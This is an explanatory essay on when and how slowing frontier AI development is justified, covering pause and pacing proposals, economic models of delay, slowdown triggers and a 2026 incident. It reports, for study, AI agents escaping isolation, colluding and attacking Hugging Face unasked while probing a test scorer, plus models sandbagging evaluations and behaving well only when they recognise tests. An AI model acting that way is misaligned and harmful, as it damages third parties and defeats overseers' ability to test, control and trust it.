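# When slowing AI development is justified, and how to hold developers to what they promise during it

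## What is meant by slowing AI development?

Slowing AI development means deliberately reducing the speed at which frontier models become more capable. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the companies that build them. Calls for a slowdown reached a wide public in March 2023, when an open letter asked for a six-month pause. In 2026 they also came from inside the industry. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement on the subject in July. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Both companies paused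 or postponed parts of their work that year.

Slowing AI development is separate from restricting the models already on sale. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that if society stopped companies tomorrow from building anything more powerful, people would go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as before.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

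The work has five stages, though a large developer runs several of them at once for different models.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer adjusts the internal numbers (weights) of a very large neural network until it predicts well what comes next in a huge body of text and other data. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), this is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, and the one in which a model acquires its basic capabilities. It requires enormous amounts of compute, the processing power used to train, study and run AI models.

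The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming jobs or mathematical problems. A grader, often another program, scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage also shapes the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, then test the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone design a biological weapon. They also check whether it cheats or deceives when it has the chance.

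Internal use often begins before any customer sees the model. Some of it is capabilities R&D, research and development meant to make future models more capable. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI says, in a figure Rodriguez cites, that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. Both numbers come from the companies, and neither measures how much the research has sped up as a result. But they do explain why internal use has become the stage that worries people most. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, happens at this stage and can proceed without any customers.

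Release is the last stage: the company opens the model to the public or to other firms.

### Where each kind of slowdown acts

A pause stops a defined activity for a time. Pacing slows progress without stopping it. A release delay holds a finished model back from customers.

| Stage | Pause | Pacing | Release delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No new large run starts | Each run stays under a compute ceiling that rises slowly | No direct effect |
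| Reinforcement learning | Training of the most capable models stops | Training continues only after the model passes a checkpoint | No direct effect |
| Testing | Risky tests stop until security improves | Tests get more time and outsiders confirm the results | Tests get more time |
| Internal use | Staff stop using the model | A new model waits before it may help with capabilities R&D | No direct effect |
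| Release | Comes later as a consequence | Comes later as a consequence | Customers wait |

A pause usually stops only some of a company's work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports, from Amodei's own account, that Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Smaller research continued in the meantime, and Amodei concedes, according to UA.News, that it will make up for part of the delay. "Pause" can refer to one training run, one type of training, or nearly everything a laboratory does with its best models, so readers learn little from the word until the company names the activity it has paused.

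Definitions of "pacing" also vary. Amodei uses it to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that third parties confirm they have. He says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses a wider definition. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. By that definition, a ten-year halt to developing AIs above the chosen level would also count as pacing. Two people who support "pacing the frontier" may therefore want quite different things.

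In the narrower sense, pacing can work through checkpoints or speed limits. A checkpoint depends on a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. Rodriguez compares it to requiring a skyscraper's builders to prove the structure is sound before they add more floors. The delay lasts until the developer can show that its safeguards work, so a developer that can do so at once loses almost no time, while one that needs three years is effectively paused. A speed limit applies whether or not anyone has found a danger. It might cap the compute for a single model or impose a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which nobody may use a new model for capabilities R&D. La Nación reports that Anthropic has set itself an experimental waiting period of 14 days, meant to keep the loop of models building models from accelerating without human supervision.

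Delaying a model's release does not by itself slow the development of capabilities. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* counts restricting a company's compute, or its use of AI to automate research, as pacing, but not holding new models back for longer safety tests. During such a delay, the company can keep training, and its staff can keep using the unreleased model to build the next one. Lost sales might eventually leave the company with less money for compute, but this indirect effect is probably weak if its investors are patient.

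### Who decides

The same slowdown can result from one company's choice, an agreement, or a legal order. For example, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is voluntary, while Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

A company acting alone can begin immediately, but it can also resume whenever it likes, and its rivals are free to carry on. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and write that a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". That cost is the company's own claim, and the statement gives no figure for it.

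An agreement among companies would spread the burden of slowing down, but competitors that jointly slow product development may break antitrust law. Amodei wants governments to help with the discussions and grant limited exemptions for safety work, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. States could also agree with one another, but each would have to worry that the others were secretly cheating.

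A legal order to slow development covers companies that would never slow down voluntarily. How good the order is depends on the legislature that writes it and the agency that applies it. Many of its critics object first to this dependence.

### The 2023 letter and the 2026 statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It appeared on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter said the pause should be verifiable but did not explain how anyone would verify it, as Fortune (2023) noted at the time. If the companies would not agree to a pause, it said, governments should impose one. Work on existing systems could continue, with the emphasis on making them safer and easier to interpret. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk,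 but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had never expected it to stop the companies, whose executives he saw as locked in a "race to the bottom". In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not call for a slowdown.

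Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. He argues that researchers would have had little to study during the pause, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is not a neutral judge, since Anthropic was competing in the race that the letter's signatories wanted to interrupt. But his objection that a pause is only worthwhile if the time can be put to use also applies to every later proposal, including his own.

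*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a more modest statement from better-placed people. Its signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to pace AI development once AI models do much of it themselves. They do not ask anyone to halt, or even to slow down yet. They argue that the world may need the option to buy time, that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The statement had 1,134 signatures in July, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), and later reached 1,386. Signatories include Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

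The personal comments some signatories added show how much the common text leaves open. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, thinks the effort will work only if it is international and warns that a bad implementation could make things worse. Leo Gao of OpenAI goes beyond the statement by calling for coordination to slow the race itself.

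### The main positions

**Halt now and negotiate.** PauseAI, a movement founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants the world to stop developing more powerful general AI systems at least until someone knows how to build them safely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, also wants an internationally agreed halt. The AI Futures Project has similar aims. Its plan *AI 2040* describes an ambitious international effort to reduce existential risk, but the US regulations that Lifland and colleagues proposed in August 2026 are tentative ideas for pacing development and do not call for an immediate stop.

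Slowing AI development can mean **moderating its pace**, which is Amodei's position and, in outline, Altman's. In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, for three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. Only the first reason would no longer apply if everyone stopped together. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. The answer would show whether the disagreement is about what is achievable or what is desirable.

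OpenAI proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and would require developers to provide proof of safeguards before passing each threshold. It favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a common measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. A lower score means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum score. Constantin observes that Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

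**Slowing AI development can mean controlling release while leaving research alone.** ChinaTalk judges that US regulation seems to be moving in this direction. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei was calling for a government power to block dangerous AI in June 2026, about three months before he asked for slower progress itself. Controlling release is attractive because the public can misuse only a product it has access to, but accidents can happen inside a laboratory without any release. In July 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei says that this incident and the acceleration of AI research by AI were the two developments that changed his mind.

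**No slowdown.** The Trump administration says the United States should not slow its AI industry, although the White House has backed a voluntary accord. According to Amodei, the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Some opponents think incumbents are protecting themselves. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) presents the proposed regulation as a way for Anthropic to hold back its competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, expects that rules only firms with armies of lawyers can afford will let those firms keep new competitors out of the market. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that Chinese critics have called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", and Amodei does support export controls while also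 wanting to coordinate with China.

The charge of self-interest deserves consideration, particularly because OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after their leaders had called for a slower pace, as The Tribune notes. But it does not settle the matter, because Amodei's rules would also bind Anthropic, and a rule can be worthwhile even if it benefits the person who proposed it.

### Two questions

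Most of these disagreements are about whether the danger the delay averts outweighs the benefits it postpones and the advantage it may give a rival. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Others see much greater harm in that delay, or doubt that a slowdown would provide the extra time.

Accepting Amodei's estimate does not settle whether developers will do the promised work. A developer could stop for six months, with all the drawbacks of a delay, and learn nothing useful before starting again. Amodei has said the time is for better operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and testing. That list is not an exit condition, which is a requirement, stated in advance, that the developer must meet before resuming the paused activity. Anthropic says it will extend its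 present delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January, so Anthropic itself will judge whether that progress is enough.

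## What does a delay cost, and what can it buy?

Weighing the danger that a delay averts against the benefits it postpones requires a common scale, which a short inequality provides.

### The break-even condition

Let p be the chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed, and q the chance after a delay of T years. Give a catastrophe a value of 0 and a good outcome that arrives on time a value of 1, and suppose each year of delay takes away a share b of that value. Full speed is then worth 1 − p on average, and the delay is worth (1 − q)(1 − bT). Delay pays when

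(1 − q)(1 − bT) > 1 − p

Solving for b gives the yearly loss at which the two options are equally good:

b = (p − q) / ((1 − q) × T)

Suppose the risk at full speed is 10% and a one-year delay lowers it to 8%. The break-even loss is 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%, so the delay is worth it if getting the good outcome a year late reduces its value by less than that. These numbers, like those in the other rows of this table, are invented.

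| Risk at full speed (p) | Risk after a one-year delay (q) | Break-even loss per year (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 48% | 3.8% |

The less each year of delay lowers the risk, the smaller the yearly loss it can justify. If the two-point reduction takes two years instead of one, the break-even loss halves to about 1.1% a year. A two-point reduction from 50% justifies a larger loss than the same reduction from 10%, because the good outcome that the delay postpones is less likely when the risk starts at 50%.

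The figure for q has to include the dangers the delay itself creates, such as a war over enforcement or a temporary halt that becomes a permanent ban. If these add one percentage point in the example, they cancel half the reduction in risk.

The size of b depends mainly on whose interests count. If all future generations count, and a good future would last a million years, then a one-year delay gives up roughly a millionth of its value, so even a tiny reduction in risk would justify the wait. If only people now alive count, b is much larger, because some of them will die during the delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths, b would be 0.75%, well below 2.2%, so the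 delay in the example would still be justified on this view. It would not be justified if it lowered the risk only from 10% to 9.8%.

### Jones: now or never

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He finds that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off.

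His simpler model starts from the value of a year of life, which in the United States is around $250,000, or about six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10% but carries a small risk of killing everyone. It is worth doing as long as the growth exceeds the risk multiplied by the ratio of the value of a year of life to yearly consumption. With a 1% yearly risk, the expected loss is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should keep running the AI. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further consumption, and eventually they should stop. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare (economists call this log utility), they should stop after 40 years. By then consumption has risen 55-fold, and humanity has taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a 2% yearly risk,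 the expected loss is 12% from the start, so the AI should never run at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how much the answer can depend on a number nobody knows.

In his fuller model, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year at the price of a single, immediate risk of extinction. He calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| How fast extra consumption loses its value | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
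|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The cut-offs in the middle column fall so sharply because in the lower two rows welfare has an upper limit, however much people consume. Even infinite consumption, delivered at once, would justify a risk of only 7.1% or 2.6%. The gain from longer lives, by contrast, does not shrink as people get richer, and a year of life saved from disease is, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as a year lost to extinction. The economic case for taking large risks therefore rests mostly on medicine.

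These percentages can mislead in a debate about delay, because Jones compares using the AI with never using it. Someone who would accept a 29% risk rather than never use the AI should still wait a year if that brought the risk down to 25%, unless the wait reduced the good outcome's value by more than about 5%. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends the model to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his pause results. In the corrected version, some pause is optimal for certain settings.

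### Bostrom: now or later

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. The operation may kill her, but she will die without it, and the surgeon may get better if she waits. He begins with the same now-or-never choice as Jones. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Developing it would therefore raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills them is below 97%.

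Bostrom then lets people choose the launch date. In his basic timing model, everyone faces a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year until the launch, and a 1-in-1,400 chance each year after a successful one. Safety work lowers the risk of a catastrophic launch by a fixed fraction each year, and the best date is the one that gives people the most expected years of life. In the invented example, the risk starts at 10% and falls by a fifth in the first year. His formula gives 1,260 expected years for an immediate launch and 1,257 for a launch one year later. A one-year delay is therefore slightly worse than launching immediately, and the best delay is about five weeks.

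That result depends on the death rate. Bostrom chose one in 40, or 2.5% a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years. That is more than three times the actual rate of 0.75%, because most of the deaths behind that average are decades away. With the actual rate, the same formula gives 1,279 expected years after a one-year delay, and the best delay is more than five years (somewhat less if the model accounts for an aging population). For short delays, his basic model overstates the loss from waiting.

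The general pattern Bostrom finds is still useful. Long waits make sense when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little. The best delay is longer for people who are averse to gambling with their lives. It is also longer for people who value the near future above the distant future if superintelligence would only make life longer, but it can be shorter for them if superintelligence would make life much better. When Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers can study the finished system, the best plan often includes a pause of months or a few years at that point.

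He also adds safety tests. Researchers run a new one each time they cut the system's risk by a fifth, and a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails a given test 20% of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but are little help in distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, they improve the expected result compared with a fixed launch date, because the decision-maker can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones.

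*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who already exist. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he warns in the preface to the forum version that an overall judgement would need to consider other important factors.

### Why companies choose differently

Jones and Bostrom both imagine someone deciding for everybody, but companies decide for themselves. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models what happens when they do so while racing towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work). Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes doom but slows the company down.

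Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads the industry to prioritize speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, because a firm that drops out is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by a rival.

One result is that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but can make it more or less dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Taking resources away, for example by capping compute, would therefore delay AGI in any market but make it less dangerous only in some. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, regulation of resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances.

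### Gan: who should give up the compute?

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, looks at the same division inside a single company and asks where extra compute for safety research should come from. The company could take it from customers, who would receive less service, or from capabilities R&D, and only the second option would slow progress.

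In his model, development at full speed uses half the compute for capabilities R&D, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. AI advances from an automated coder to a system better than the top human experts in 18 months. Part of the danger builds up with each month that a dangerous system is in use, and the rest comes with each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger in proportion, so knowledge gained earlier reduces more of the total danger.

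Gan takes his risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance that humans lose control at 75% at full speed and 40% under a regime that requires safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe). Gan treats the drop to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the period and sets the productivity of safety research to match. With those inputs, the break-even inequality gives b = 0.35 / 0.60, or 58%, so a year's pause would be worthwhile unless it destroyed more than that share of the future's value. This result follows from the judgements used as inputs, so it cannot count as evidence for a pause.

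In the baseline for Gan's main results, customers may lose services worth up to 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the company spends that compute on safety at a constant rate, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Spending it early lowers the chance to 51%. In that case, more than a third of all compute goes to safety at first, and the share returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. If the chance starts at 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. These figures are outputs of a calibrated model, not measurements, and Gan describes them as a conditional scenario built from judgements about risk.

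| Policy in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay to any capability |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None |
| Customers give up 11.5% of services | 51% | None |
| Customers give up 69% of services | 30% | None |
| The same loss of services, but capabilities R&D may also slow | 21% | 2.8 months |

The falls to 51% and 14% therefore don't measure the value of a delay, because no model arrives later. But because of them, a proposal for a slowdown should have to do better than full speed with much more safety research, not just better than full speed as companies practise it now. In the baseline, also allowing cuts to capabilities R&D lowers the risk by less than one further point. Slowing down adds a much larger reduction when the sacrifice is larger, because little more can then be taken from customers.

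Slowing capabilities R&D gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes people to existing models for longer. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from capabilities R&D would reduce danger less than taking it from customers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, a 12-month pause lowers the risk only if it begins within roughly the first 13 months of the 18-month period.

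Who should give up the compute also depends on what happens after the 18 months. If customers can use all the compute that capabilities R&D then frees up, they lose a lot when it finishes late, and in the baseline they do better to give up some service now. If they cannot use it, it is better to slow capabilities R&D. That is also better when capabilities R&D takes more than about 64% of compute, because each cut then causes less delay. By Anthropic's own accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That would favor slowing capabilities R&D, although the 73% includes compute for free users and the company's internal use.

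Gan's planner has some advantages that real governments lack. It regulates one company, sees what each chip is doing and can enforce the division. Gan models a rival only as a 12-month limit on delay. Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, but finds that relaxing this assumption hardly changes who should pay.

### Who bears the cost

Delay does the most harm to people who die or stay ill because a treatment comes too late. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He sells AI, but he is also a leading advocate of pacing, which makes his high estimate of the harm from delay notable. But delaying frontier models by a year would not always delay cures by a year. Researchers could keep using existing models, and new drugs would still have to go through clinical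 trials, which may be what holds them up.

A delay would also make consumers wait longer for cheaper and better services. Extra income is worth most to people who have little, so Jones expects the poor to be more willing than the rich to gamble on AI. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion for the old and the sick, who have less to lose and less time to wait. He worries that the people who control the launch will usually be neither old nor sick, and may keep finding reasons to put it off. Both arguments assume that the benefits would reach the poor and the sick. If the gains went mainly to shareholders in a few rich countries, the poor would share the risk of extinction with little prospect of the reward. People whose jobs AI threatens might gain from a delay, since they would have longer to adapt.

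AI companies and their investors would lose revenue. This matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to pause, but it is a poor measure of what society loses. If customers move to a rival's equally good model, the rival gains the revenue and society loses little, so the b in the inequality should count only the value that users go without. A company acting alone therefore stands to lose more than society does, and is likely to slow down too little even if it is sincere about the danger. Amodei argues that coordination would remove the commercial disadvantage. It could protect each company's position relative to the others, but they would all still wait longer for the revenue they expected from better models. A country that slows down may also lose some of its lead over a rival.

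Finally, a slowdown allows more time for power to concentrate. It could protect incumbents, as some opponents already suspect. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security would push the work towards the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater chance of a coup assisted by AI, and that the powers needed to enforce a halt could become oppressive. Everyone outside the favoured group would be harmed. But it is unclear whether a slowdown makes the concentration of power worse overall, because a fast race could also leave one company or government far ahead of the rest. Amodei counts extra time for public deliberation as a benefit. If a seizure of power would be irreversible, it belongs in both p and q.

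### Is delay itself deadly?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because ageing and disease will kill almost everyone now alive within a century unless some new technology prevents it. On this view a pause is not a safe default, since each year of it would allow up to 62 million deaths, which matter as much as deaths in a catastrophe.

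The argument is right that waiting does harm, but it does not show that the harm outweighs the benefit. In the invented example, a one-year delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay saves about 160 million lives on average, against at most 62 million lost. Counting only people alive today, and assuming superintelligence would have prevented every death, a one-year delay has to cut a 10% risk by about 0.7 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. On these assumptions, anyone who thinks a year of safety work would reduce the risk by less than that should oppose the delay. The main dispute is therefore over how much a year of safety work would reduce the risk.

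The case for delay is far stronger still if future people count. A delay means that early generations get the benefits of AI later or not at all, whereas extinction means that no future people ever live. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. Many people reject the premise that future people count in this way, because they think someone who never exists has lost nothing.

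One of Jones's results is an argument against a permanent ban on AI but is barely relevant to a short delay. When he gives the far future much more weight and assumes AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk of extinction rises above 90%, because every later generation also lives longer. But this again compares getting AI now with never getting it. If AI arrives a year late, nearly all of those generations still get the longer lives.

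Even someone who cares only about preventing extinction should not wait forever, because a pandemic or a nuclear war could cause it first. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder weighs these background risks against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. The best time to launch comes when another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by no more than the background risk of waiting that year.

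## When is the right time to slow down?

A year of safety work does more good at some times than at others, so anyone planning a slowdown has to choose when it starts as well as how long it lasts. Most people would wait for a trigger, an observation that they think should start the slowdown, and few propose a specific date.

### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | What someone would observe | What can go wrong | When the signal comes |
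|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A model passes tests for a dangerous ability | The tests measure the wrong thing, or the model underperforms | After training, perhaps before any harm |
| Serious incident | A model causes harm or nearly does | People dispute how serious it was | After the event |
| Faster AI research | Models improve faster than before, and AI is the reason | Short trends mislead, and the best data are confidential | Months after the acceleration begins |
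| Safety work falling behind | Developers cannot show that they can control the next model | Nobody has an agreed measure | Early, if anyone looks |

A capability threshold is the easiest trigger to write into a rule, because developers already test their models for dangerous abilities. But the tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, looked at AI-written code that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it, so a threshold based on that benchmark might trigger a slowdown too early.

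Other thresholds would trigger a slowdown too late. Lifland and colleagues expect that some companies might deliberately make their models underperform to avoid tighter limits, though they think auditors could probably catch this. A test also stops measuring improvement once models solve nearly all of it. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic gave this as a reason it was less sure in August 2026 how much AI was speeding up its research. A developer can also set the threshold too high. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

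An incident is hard to dispute as a reason to slow down, because something has actually happened. But the warning comes after the harm or near miss, and whether it comes in time is partly luck, because a flaw may first appear in a weak model that does little damage or in one strong enough to do a great deal.

Safety work falling behind is the trigger most closely tied to whether developers can supervise the models they are about to build, which is what matters. One sign would be that safety tests stop working. METR's researchers compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of capability and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the test environment looks fake. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while being tested.

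Anthropic's postponement of pretraining is roughly an example of this trigger. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused the delay and that the company wanted better safeguards and alignment than it had. But a company keen to continue can declare its safety work adequate, and a cautious one can always find more to study.

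### The case for waiting

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, which is a reason to wait to slow down until models are worth studying. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, researchers can learn much more from a month of alignment research now than they could have in 2023.

Lifland and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the period in which AI does most AI research. They want most of the slowdown to come late in that period, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. They criticise one of their own proposals, which would limit capabilities R&D to a constant share of compute, because most of the time it gained would come while models were still relatively weak.

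A company can also use its lead only once. If it is six months ahead of its closest rival, it can give up those months now or keep them for a later model. Political goodwill may run out too. The blog Tech Trenches treats the warnings of 2026 as the latest in a series that began in 2019, when OpenAI called its model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. It notes that this year's warnings have all come close to a product launch or a fundraising event, though it concedes that it cannot prove anyone timed them. Even if nobody did, people who have heard many warnings may ignore one that matters.

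### The case for starting early

Amodei's comparison with bacteria is about alignment research. A slowdown also makes time for work that doesn't require powerful models, such as securing laboratories, writing laws and training inspectors. Legislatures are especially slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. If that comparison is fair, governments have to start preparing long before they want to act.

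Lifland and colleagues think the US government could order companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, but that preparation would make the slowdown less burdensome and more effective. Their simplest option is a temporary halt to improving frontier models. They prefer a legal limit on risk, which requires more competent assessors than now exist. A government that waits until a slowdown is triggered to start preparing may therefore be able to order only a temporary halt.

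Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that premature regulation could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, but thinks a mature understanding of the risks could easily take decades. He suggests that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them as they find problems. Critics would find such commitments vague and poorly justified, but he thinks they should worry more about how often companies improve them.

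Most of this preparation does not require anyone to stop training models, so one can agree with Amodei about 2023 and still think that governments have wasted the time since. Preparing early and slowing down late is a sensible compromise, but it only works if the trigger for slowing down is confirmed soon enough. Gan calculated that a year's pause would have to start within 13 months, so a trigger that took a year to confirm would leave about a month before that deadline.

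### False alarms and late starts

How likely an alarm must be to be true before it justifies a delay depends partly on how much the delay takes away. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a true alarm means a 10% risk of catastrophe, which a one-year delay would lower to 8%, and a false alarm means there was no risk. In either case, the delay takes away 0.75% of the value of a good outcome, the figure that came from counting only people now alive. The delay is then worthwhile if the alarm is more than 36% likely to be true. If the delay takes away 1.5%, because it also uses up part of a lead or some goodwill, the alarm has to be at least 71% likely to be true.

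The required confidence therefore depends heavily on how much harm a false alarm would do. A first pause of one month to investigate would do a twelfth as much harm as a pause of a year, so weaker evidence can justify it, provided a month is long enough to learn something. Lifland and colleagues likewise see a temporary halt as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

Slowing down too late can be much worse than slowing down for a false alarm, because a company that stopped unnecessarily can start again, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. This does not justify acting on every alarm. Each unnecessary pause still does some harm, and a series of them may make a country unwilling to stop when it should.

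### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

On 26 August, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

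Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He runs Anthropic, a rival company, and might have been tempted to exaggerate, but he also writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. METR found that hundreds of agents worked together on something nobody had asked them to do, which supports his argument about how they behave. The timeline for the larger attack is Amodei's own forecast, and METR's findings do not establish it.

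The incident exposed a serious fault before the agents could do much harm, and OpenAI paused some of its training in the weeks that followed. But OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended. A faster or more destructive attack would have left no time for a slowdown to help.

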